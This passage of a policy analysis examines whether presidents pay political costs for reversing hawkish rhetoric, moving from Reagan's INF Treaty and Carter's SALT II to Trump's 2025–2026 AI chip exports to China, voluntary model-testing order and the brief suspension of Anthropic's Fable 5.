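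Some of the treaty's supporters in the Senate feared that election-year politics would delay it until 1989. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2012), the delay ended because the two leaders were due to exchange the ratified texts at a summit in Moscow at the end of May. The Senate voted just in time for the summit. Reagan did not take back the words "evil empire" until after the vote, when he said in Moscow that they belonged to "another time and another era".

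Republican voters' support for the treaty did not keep the United States in it. Trump withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. The American Conservative's *Survey* reported that 55 percent of Republicans in a University of Maryland survey opposed leaving. When voters care only mildly about arms control, a president can either pursue it or abandon it.

### What a hawk's signature tells the Senate

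Reagan may have paid little for the treaty because he was a hawk. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain why with a formal model, in which each politician judges military spending by the formula

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of American resources that goes to the military, f is the rival's share, and g is how hawkish the politician is. The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is America's share of what the two countries are competing for, weighted by how much the politician cares about it.

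Suppose, with made-up numbers, that both countries spend 0.3 and a treaty would cut both to 0.2. If the rival complies, America still gets half the prize, and every politician gains the 0.1 saved. If the rival cheats and keeps spending 0.3, America's share falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the net gain from signing is 0.1 − 0.1g. A dove with a g of 0.5 still gains 0.05, while a hawk with a g of 2 loses 0.1.

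The dove would therefore sign even if the rival were certain to cheat, and the hawk would not. Most senators know less than the president about the rival's intentions, but they can infer that the treaty is safe if a hawk signs it, though not if a dove does.

A dovish president can still win ratification by finding an endorser, a well-informed and fairly hawkish senator whom other senators trust. The endorser can demand something in return, usually more military spending in areas outside the treaty. Kreps and her co-authors call this concession a "ratification premium". Other senators can believe the endorsement even when they know the president made concessions to get it, because the endorser would have demanded more for an unsafe treaty.

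One list of major arms control agreements with Moscow since 1945 includes 15. The United States ratified all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. With so few cases, the difference is not statistically significant, so most of the evidence comes from comparing pairs of similar treaties.

### Carter and SALT II

One pair is the two rounds of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which limited long-range nuclear weapons. Richard Nixon signed the first agreements in 1972, and the Senate approved the main treaty by 88 to 2. Nixon promised the military a new submarine and a new bomber in return for its support, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said these were things the administration was "determined to do anyway".

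Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. He had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating all nuclear weapons, and had since cancelled the bomber that Nixon promised. Henry Jackson, a hawkish senator from Carter's own party, compared the treaty to appeasement at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, also opposed it. The White House then turned to Sam Nunn, a Democrat known for his expertise on defence, who wanted the military budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent after inflation instead of the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter resisted for months, but on 12 December he announced an increase of about 4 percent.

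Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on ratification. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in mid to late August. Carter's dovishness made ratification slow and difficult. That alone did not doom SALT II, but the delay meant the treaty was still unratified when the Soviet Union invaded.

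Carter and Reagan also faced different Soviet leaders. By the time the Senate voted on the INF Treaty, Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan. Goldfien argues that Gorbachev's dovishness contributed at least as much to the outcome as Reagan's hawkishness, since Gorbachev could make bold offers without worrying about an election. In one poll, twice as many Americans viewed Gorbachev favourably as unfavourably. Comparing the 93 votes for Reagan's treaty with Carter's, which never came to a vote, therefore overstates the advantage of being a hawk.

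On 20 May 1988, a few senators backed an amendment to postpone the INF Treaty until Reagan certified that Moscow was complying with SALT II, which the United States had never ratified. The Senate set the amendment aside by 89 to 8 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 570*).

### A hawk, a dove and China

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) found that hawks are better placed at home to begin a reconciliation with an enemy. It used experiments, which can separate the effect of a leader's reputation from that of the rival's behaviour. In the main one, which Mattes and Weeks described in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020), they told 1,200 American adults in 2017 about an imaginary president in 2027 who was in a dispute with China over the Arctic. They randomly described the president as a hawk or a dove, and as a Republican or a Democrat. In half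 the stories the president withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the other half nothing changed.

The conciliatory move raised disapproval of a dove by 35.4 percentage points and of a hawk by 12. When China responded by taking advantage of the United States, both lost support, and the dove lost more. When China responded in a friendly way, the hawk ended up more popular than if nothing had changed, while the dove still ended up less popular. Respondents were more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest, and they saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate.

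This 23-point advantage comes from respondents who read about the president's general outlook, not about a promise that the president then broke. It therefore concerns P, which a hawkish reputation lowers, and not A, which a broken pledge adds. The advantage is about as large as the penalty for an empty threat in earlier experiments, but that doesn't mean the two cancel out and tough talk does a president no harm.

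The dominance language also doesn't explain the whole advantage. Trump had fought a trade war with China long before 2025, and Reagan was a famous anti-communist long before 1983. The effect of their rhetoric depends on how much more hawkish it made each of them look, which for Trump was probably very little. A president without his record might gain more from such rhetoric, but would also look more inconsistent after signing an agreement.

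Researchers have disagreed about whether Trump has a hawk's advantage. Before his 2018 summit with North Korea's leader, Mattes and Weeks (2018) argued that his reputation would probably help him at home. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace*, were more doubtful. They thought he might be too hawkish to make the concessions a deal required, and that Democratic voters might reject any agreement simply because it was his. I think a hawk's signature reassures people only if they believe he would refuse a bad deal. Trump likes announcing deals, including with China's leader, Xi Jinping, so senators may learn less from his signature than they did from Reagan's.

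Xi also lacks Gorbachev's reputation in the United States. In a 2019 follow-up study of 1,455 people, Mattes and Weeks found that Americans disapproved more of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they doubted that the other country would keep its side of the agreement. An American hawk would still need strong inspections to win support for a cap.

### From missiles to models

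Inspections were easier for the INF Treaty than for limits on frontier AI. Missiles are large and come from known factories, and a ban on a whole class of them is simpler to check than a ceiling because finding a single one proves a violation. The two countries had destroyed the last of the banned missiles by 1991, so Reagan's successor could point to empty launch sites as evidence of compliance.

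An AI model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes, and a cap would leave most models legal. Inspectors would have to decide whether a new model was too capable, or monitor the chips and research that could produce such a model. Even if China complied fully, a president could not show anything being destroyed on television, and opponents could still claim that China was cheating in secret. These problems would raise P for any president. They would also weaken the hawk's advantage, because even voters who trust a hawk's judgement must believe that the hawk can find out what China is doing.

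The INF Treaty covered only a small part of the American arsenal. Reagan kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so he could tell worried senators that the country remained strong. A cap on frontier AI would restrict the technology that Trump said America must dominate. A president could still offer hawkish senators something outside the cap, such as stricter controls on chip exports or more money for military uses of existing models. Carter's experience suggests making such an offer early.

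The larger difference is that the US government owned the missiles, so Reagan could order the armed forces to remove them, and no company lost a product it was selling to the public. Kreps and colleagues warn that their argument may not apply well to issues such as trade, where interest groups have a lot to gain or lose. Those groups lobby Congress, expect concessions of their own, and supply information that competes with the president's. AI fits that description much better than arms control does.

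AI companies may also know more about their models than the president does. When Reagan declared the INF Treaty safe, senators could assume that he had seen intelligence they had not. But the head of an AI company who says that a frozen model is harmless, or that a Chinese rival is six months behind, can claim to know more than the White House, and the president's hawkish reputation would not settle that dispute.

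The most useful endorser might therefore come from the industry. Support from an executive whose company stood to lose billions from a cap would reassure senators for the same reason a hawk's support does. Senators would have to check who stood to lose, because the company with the best model might welcome a halt that stopped its rivals from catching up.

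## Advanced chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026

The AI Action Plan called for denying rivals access to advanced compute. Nine days before the White House published the plan, Nvidia announced that the administration would let it sell AI chips to China again, and by December 2025 Trump had approved sales of a much stronger chip. These sales were his first clear departure from dominance rhetoric, and the reaction to them gives some idea of the political damage such a departure does.

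### What Trump allowed

The dispute began with the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made slow enough to comply with Biden's export limits.

| Date | Decision | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Commerce blocks H20 sales to China | Nvidia needs a licence, with no end date |
| July 2025 | Commerce reverses course | Officials assure Nvidia that they will grant licences |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to share revenue | Each pays the government 15 percent of its revenue from the licensed chips |
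| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200 | Approved customers only; the government takes 25 percent; Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stay off limits |
| January 2026 | Commerce writes the H200 decision into its rules | Case-by-case licences, with sales to China limited to half the volume sold in the United States |

The H200 was the larger concession because it can perform more than six times as many operations per second as the H20 and matches the H100. Trump also changed how the government took its share. The 15 percent arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Under the H200 deal, the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect its 25 percent as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

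The Commerce Department seems to have hurried to approve the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, pressed staff to speed up licences.

China's government refused most H200 deliveries, apparently because it wanted to create demand for Chinese chips. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If these were all H200s, at an assumed price of $30,000 each, China got about 80,000 of them, with 8 percent of the computing power of Stargate's Abilene campus. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these sales.

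That same week Commerce tightened the rules for Chinese companies that rent powerful American chips in data centres outside China. It now treats this remote access as an export. Data centre owners have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off those customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which draws on the research firm of that name. The firm also estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. An H200 and the equipment around it need roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 80,000 of them would need just over 0.1 gigawatts. If the firm is right, Chinese developers gained far more from restricted chips than from that quarter's licensed sales.

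The H200 itself remains legal to sell to China, case by case.

### Dominance as market share

Sacks argued that selling chips to a rival served American dominance. Developers in China write their software for Nvidia's chips, and if they could no longer buy them, they would switch to chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. Huawei would then have the money and experience to improve its products and sell them to the rest of the world. By selling China older chips, the United States would hold Huawei back and keep the best chips for itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the argument more crudely in July 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

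In April 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported.

In the AI Action Plan, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio had already counted worldwide use of American technology as a form of winning. But they wrote about selling it to allies and recommended denying it to rivals. Selling to China extended to a rival the policy that the plan had set out for allies.

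The two meanings of dominance can conflict. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that American companies have 100 units of computing power and Chinese companies have 10, all on Chinese chips. The United States then sells China 5 units, which costs Chinese chipmakers 2 units of orders. China now has 13 units, and the American share of its market has risen from zero to 38 percent. But the American lead in computing power has fallen from 10 to 1 to about 7.7 to 1. If American companies would otherwise have bought those 5 units, leaving them with 95, the lead has fallen to about 7.3 to 1. Sacks could accurately cite the market share as a gain in dominance, and his critics could accurately cite the smaller lead as a loss.

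Critics base their case on the second number. The United States is furthest ahead in compute, so selling chips to China narrows the lead that matters most for frontier AI. Critics also doubt that American companies could ever hold the Chinese market. They expect China to buy Nvidia's chips only until its own are good enough, and meanwhile to use them to train better models, including for its military.

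China's refusal of most H200s complicates both sides' arguments. Chinese developers cannot become dependent on chips that their government turns away, so the refusal supports the critics' view of what Beijing wants. But it also means that the licensed sales probably gave away less of the American lead than the critics feared. Testing Sacks's argument would have taken years of large sales, which did not happen.

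### The reaction in Congress

Opposition came quickly from both parties. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, objected to the return of H20 sales to China. Twenty national security specialists also objected that month, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

Legislators then tried to restrict the sales by law. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the annual defence bill. That same month, Trump approved H200 sales, even though Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had just proposed freezing the export limits for 30 months.

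They did better in 2026. In July Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the next defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the bill's limits on chip exports, as Mills reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). Some conservatives took the companies' side. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to leave such provisions out for the sake of the American chip industry. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three measures to the final bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them:

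- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make chips, and press allies to do the same.

Congress had not passed the package by 4 December, though it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

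Even this package would leave most of Trump's decision in place. He had already excluded Blackwell chips in December 2025, so the ban would mainly stop him from allowing them later. The H200 would still be available case by case, although Congress could now object to a licence. The law may therefore permit sales that legislators of both parties spent more than a year attacking.

Events largely unrelated to Trump's promises had also changed the mood. Investigators were looking into the smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China and into Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. Huang stepped down in November and soon returned. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The November rule came during this scandal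 and amid divisions in the administration over chip sales, as Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) noted. It is therefore hard to say how much the earlier criticism contributed.

### Was it an audience cost?

Scott came close to accusing the administration of abandoning its pledge. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records him saying that the AI race "is not simply about market share" but about preserving American "dominance for generations to come". He was using the administration's own word to reject Sacks's definition. American Compass, a conservative think tank, also put "American AI Dominance" in the subtitle of a paper calling for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China.

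Most of the criticism was about things other than Trump's promise of dominance. Warren accused Huang and his friends in the administration of "selling out" for money. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, said Commerce appeared not to be enforcing the export controls, as Hanson reported in *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (2026). The promise gave critics a useful word, but the senators could have made a strong case on both points without it, so these complaints belong mainly in P, the political cost of the policy itself.

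Trump also avoided much of the blame. Although he publicly supported Huang, the Republican senators at the hearing directed their anger at Huang and Nvidia. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to testify on 17 December (Lotz and Pantazi, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, 2026). Thom Tillis, a Republican, proposed it, and no senator objected aloud (Faisal, *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing*, 2026). A chip licence involves a department and a company, and either can be blamed for it. A president would find it harder to blame the Commerce Secretary for a cap he had signed with Xi himself.

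### What voters thought

The sales were also unpopular with the public. American Compass (2026) commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in early May 2026, and 58 percent of respondents wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China. Support for a ban was 67 percent among Republicans and 50 percent among Democrats.

A large minority of respondents supported some chip sales to China. Thirty-three percent would sell only less advanced chips, which the survey described as a year or two behind the best, and 9 percent would sell the most advanced. Trump's H200 policy was close to the middle option, so about 42 percent accepted something at least as permissive. Because few people vote on this issue, a president can survive a 58 to 42 split on it.

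The survey also asked opponents of unrestricted sales to choose the best reason for their position. Only 17 percent of those who wanted a complete ban and 18 percent of those who would sell older chips chose the argument that the United States is in a race with China and should build the biggest possible lead. Among supporters of a complete ban, 44 percent chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government. If voters had been punishing Trump for breaking his promise to win the race, more of them would probably have chosen the race as their reason. The survey's chart shows that half of respondents considered winning the race at least somewhat important (its summary gives 54 percent), and a quarter said AI was not a race.

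By 66 percent to 12, the same people preferred that Trump seek more economic cooperation with China at his coming meeting with Xi rather than take a hard line that would separate the two economies. The survey defined strong "China hawks" as people who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment in the United States and chip exports to China. Even they favoured cooperation, by 55 percent to 24.

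American Compass campaigns against chip exports, but a March poll by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos found a similar pattern. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) reports that 7 in 10 Americans would bar companies from selling sensitive technology to China, while 62 percent opposed a significant reduction in trade. Only 42 percent followed news about relations with China at least somewhat closely.

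Neither poll asked about a cap on frontier AI, and support for trade in goods may not extend to one. But the answers suggest that voters can distrust China and still want agreements with it. A cap would not require the United States to send China any chips, which is what voters most disliked. The argument that AI is dangerous was popular, which would help a president defend a cap, although many of the respondents who agreed with it may have been thinking of the danger from China rather than from AI itself.

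### Who would defend a cap

Trump redefined dominance with modest political damage. He allowed the chip sales for most of a year, and his promise of dominance seems to have added little to the criticism of the sales. A president who wanted to redefine dominance again, as a lead protected by a treaty, could take some encouragement from that.

Nvidia, however, was a powerful supporter of the chip sales. It stood to profit from them, and it had money, lobbyists and a chief executive who could call the president. Banks told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act. A cap would hurt Nvidia, because companies that cannot train larger models need fewer chips, but it would hurt the AI developers more.

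Large companies do not always win. The administration issued the November rule even though the investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data centre revenue next year. But China hawks in both parties wanted that rule. Because the hawks and Nvidia disagreed over chip exports, Trump had strong allies whichever side he took. In a fight over a cap, the hawks could easily side with the companies, because the hawks would expect China to cheat and the companies would want to keep training.

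A president would need to split them. In her opening statement at the hearing, Warren attacked the chip sales as a gift to the Chinese military and called for reining in "unlimited development" of AI. A president could likewise offer hawks tight chip controls along with a cap. The tracking in the Chip Security Act would also help inspectors find American chips abroad. But Beijing denounced the export measures in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. China would want the controls removed before it signed, though they are the concession most likely to win over the Senate.

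## The 2026 order on government testing of new models

The administration's spring 2026 plan to check American developers' AI models before release is a closer test of the 2025 rhetoric than selling chips to China was. The chip sales helped a rival but put no new limits on American developers, whereas a cap on frontier AI would.

The plan began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April. According to the company, Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and exploit them if a user told it to. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

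Officials soon restricted Mythos without a formal rule. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies. Officials did not examine as closely OpenAI's plans to widen access to a model that was almost as capable.

### From licensing to voluntary tests

Some officials wanted more than voluntary checks. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, publicly suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration runs for new medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied on social media that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that by 8 May the planned order did not require government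 approval of new models.

Under the draft that later leaked, the National Security Agency would decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model" through classified tests of its hacking abilities. Developers of such models could choose to give the government access up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The day before the planned signing, *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the order would not settle what to do if testers judged a model unsafe.

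Most leading developers already let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that this testing began under Biden.

### The cancelled signing

Trump had invited the heads of the AI companies to watch him sign the order on 21 May, but he called off the signing a few hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters. He said the United States was "leading China" and "leading everybody", and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He also feared that the order "could have been a blocker" (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

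David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March but still advised the White House from outside, had made much the same argument to Trump that morning. The fullest account is *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). Sacks had reviewed the order that week, and officials thought he supported it. The evening before the ceremony, he began to worry that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory. He then phoned Trump without telling White House staff, and argued that companies were already cooperating and that government review would slow innovation and hurt America in its race with China. This account relies on anonymous sources, though several news organisations reported the call. Sacks did not comment.

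The part played by other industry leaders is less certain. Semafor, a news site, named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who persuaded the White House to drop the order, with help from allies in the National Economic Council and the vice president's office. Musk called a similar report false and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to Pigman (2026), in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

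Other motives had little to do with China. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive term for people who fear an AI catastrophe (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). Industry officials had asked for a 14-day window instead of 90. Four people told Cai and colleagues that Trump also delayed the signing because several chief executives, invited at short notice, could not come.

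### What changed in twelve days

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is nearly identical to the leaked draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Cancelled draft, May 2026 | Signed order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
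| Participation | Mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model | Access to the model |
| Length of early access | None | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Models covered | Mainly those trained with over 10^26 operations | Those with advanced hacking abilities | Those with advanced hacking abilities |
| Licence needed for release | No | No | No |

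The only important change was the cut from 90 days to 30. Sacks called it a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). He also understood that the order would apply only to models much better at hacking than earlier ones, not to routine updates.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credited Sacks with keeping the scheme voluntary and pushing for a clause against licensing. He may have won those points earlier, because the draft Trump refused to sign also made the scheme voluntary and had the same clause against licensing, word for word, as the final order.

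That clause is weaker than Sacks implied when he wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. The clause only prevents officials from reading that section of the order as permission to create one. Congress, or an agency with authority under another law, could still require licences.

### How officials distinguished it from Biden's order

The administration presented the order as the opposite of Biden's. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasted Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's "working hand-in-hand with American industry". In a post that Sacks quoted, the White House science office wrote, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

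The main difference is that Biden required companies to report and Trump did not. But a developer that volunteers under Trump's order could reveal more to the government than Biden's rule required, because government experts would be able to examine the model itself, while Biden's rule gave officials only what companies chose to test and write down.

Officials also kept the dominance language of 2025. In the order, Trump promised cybersecurity that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance", and in the fact sheet, officials promised that the United States would continue "to dominate globally". A president who wanted to present a cap as part of dominance could use the same language.

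However, the draft that Trump rejected on 21 May already included the promise to enhance dominance. If he had worried only that oversight would look like a broken promise, that wording should have reassured him. He signed after officials shortened the review. This fits an objection to the policy itself, or pressure from companies that wanted quicker releases, better than an audience cost.

### The June memorandum

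On 5 June Trump issued a second directive, on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". Agencies must also test the reliability and security of the AI they adopt. Their contracts must bar companies from switching off a system that troops depend on, or from making major changes to it without government approval. With limited exceptions, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies.

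Trump wrote those terms after a quarrel with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum is a restraint. Klare, whose article is discussed below, sees the testing requirements and the ban on unlawful surveillance as signs of greater caution. The privacy group EPIC takes the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), calling the memorandum's promises about civil liberties "lip service". The memorandum governs what the government buys and what its suppliers may forbid, but does not limit how capable a model can be.

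In it, Trump also promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". That promise would be awkward for a president who agreed to the same limit on AI as China. But Trump also told intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI, which would help inspectors check whether China was complying.

### Fable 5 goes offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, a week after the memorandum, the company received a much more forceful government directive. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the directive that evening, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that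 the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

Anthropic shut down both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality, although the directive did not require it to cut off Americans. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

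Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards. PBS reported that Trump agreed with the concern, and his officials imposed the restrictions. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

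The two sides then reached a settlement. Anthropic trained a filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

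These were export controls, but they worked much like the licensing that Trump had just disclaimed. When Commerce lifted them, it wrote that "A license is no longer required" to export the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The clause in the June order did not prevent the controls, because Commerce was using a different legal power. The episode also made the voluntary scheme look less voluntary, since a company has a strong reason to submit its next model for testing if the government can take its best product off the market in an evening. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, noted that officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to vetted partners.

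These controls restricted foreigners' access to finished models. A team made up only of Americans could have continued to train a stronger one, so a president who wanted a cap could not simply reuse them. But the controls show that a president can act against a frontier developer very quickly without asking Congress.

### Did the rhetoric hold?

CSIS concluded that the "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, had kept control of policy. It expected little practical change, because companies were already sharing models voluntarily and the order mostly brought more agencies into that arrangement. It thought the alarm over Mythos had barely changed the administration's overall approach.

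The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) instead described a "small but meaningful shift" away from "all gas-no brakes rhetoric", which it attributed to Mythos and the coming midterm elections. Klare's article for the Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), went further. It treated the order and the memorandum together as a "more cautious, custodial stance" and contrasted them with the January 2025 order and the AI Action Plan.

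CSIS reads the order's text more accurately, since the order gave companies no new duties. But CSIS and the German Marshall Fund assessed only the order. The export controls on Fable are stronger evidence of a shift than anything in the order, because they removed a leading American model from the market. The official language did not change, and Trump kept promising dominance while his officials restricted the companies expected to achieve it.

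Klare's evidence for caution is weaker where he relies on the memorandum. The memorandum's contract terms mainly stop companies from restricting the government, and one restriction Anthropic had wanted was a limit on autonomous weapons. A government can want tight control over AI companies and still want the most powerful models it can get.

### Who made Trump pay?

Before the president signed the order, a small group with direct access to him resisted testing and won a shorter review. Public criticism of the signed order came mostly from people who wanted it to do more. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans", California Insider reported, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, reacted similarly.

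Much of Trump's movement also wanted stricter rules. Before the planned signing, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters urged him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. Polls also found that large majorities of Republicans supported testing. Republican voters and legislators did not visibly revolt over the June order, and the House Republican Policy Committee circulated a one-page explanation of it.

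That is encouraging for a president who wants to restrain AI, but the order required so little that few people had reason to punish Trump for it. The export controls are a harder test. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan, saying that the willingness to cut off foreign users showed the strategy behind Trump's AI export programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. Ball's remark is close to an inconsistency cost, since he was holding the administration to a policy it announced in July 2025.

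Other critics objected more to how officials had acted. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, an article for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, called the officials' approach "vibe policymaking" with no clear standard. A president could answer that complaint with clear rules, which a negotiated cap would have to include.

Trump showed little sign of worrying about either criticism. When Axios (2026) asked whether Anthropic was a threat to national security, he answered, "not now, but a week ago, maybe". He also said of the technology that "you can't play games with it". He could point to a specific danger, and the target was a company that had already fallen out with his administration. A cap, however, would affect every leading developer, including those on good terms with him.

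### Was China the real reason?

Trump may have sincerely feared losing to China on 21 May, but the draft gave little basis for that fear. Sacks had predicted on television that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. If that was the American lead, a 90-day delay would have used up half of it and a 30-day delay a sixth, but the review would have delayed only a model's release. In the meantime, the developer could have used the model internally and trained its successor. It would have lost sales, and perhaps lessons from early customers, more than technical progress.

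There is a better case that slower releases would hurt the country. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the order but accepted that 90 days was a real drawback in a fast-moving race. They noted that companies had recently released six models in three months, and doubted that CAISI had the staff to review so many. CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to the German Marshall Fund. Those problems justify a shorter window or a larger staff, and the June order did shorten the window.

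The companies were divided, so the China argument was not simply a cover for the industry's interests. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had two of the most advanced models, supported voluntary testing. Both were already holding back their strongest hacking models, so the order would have burdened them less than it might have burdened a rival that wanted to release such a model widely. Sacks's record is more consistent on regulation than on China. He defended selling American chips to Chinese companies and opposed a review of American models, and in both cases he wanted fewer restrictions on American business. He justified both positions as ways to win the race, which suggests that the goal of winning can be used to justify quite different policies.

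Rivalry with China had been a reason to leave American developers alone in May, but in June it also became a reason to keep their best models away from foreigners. One worry among officials was that a group with ties to China could already use Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

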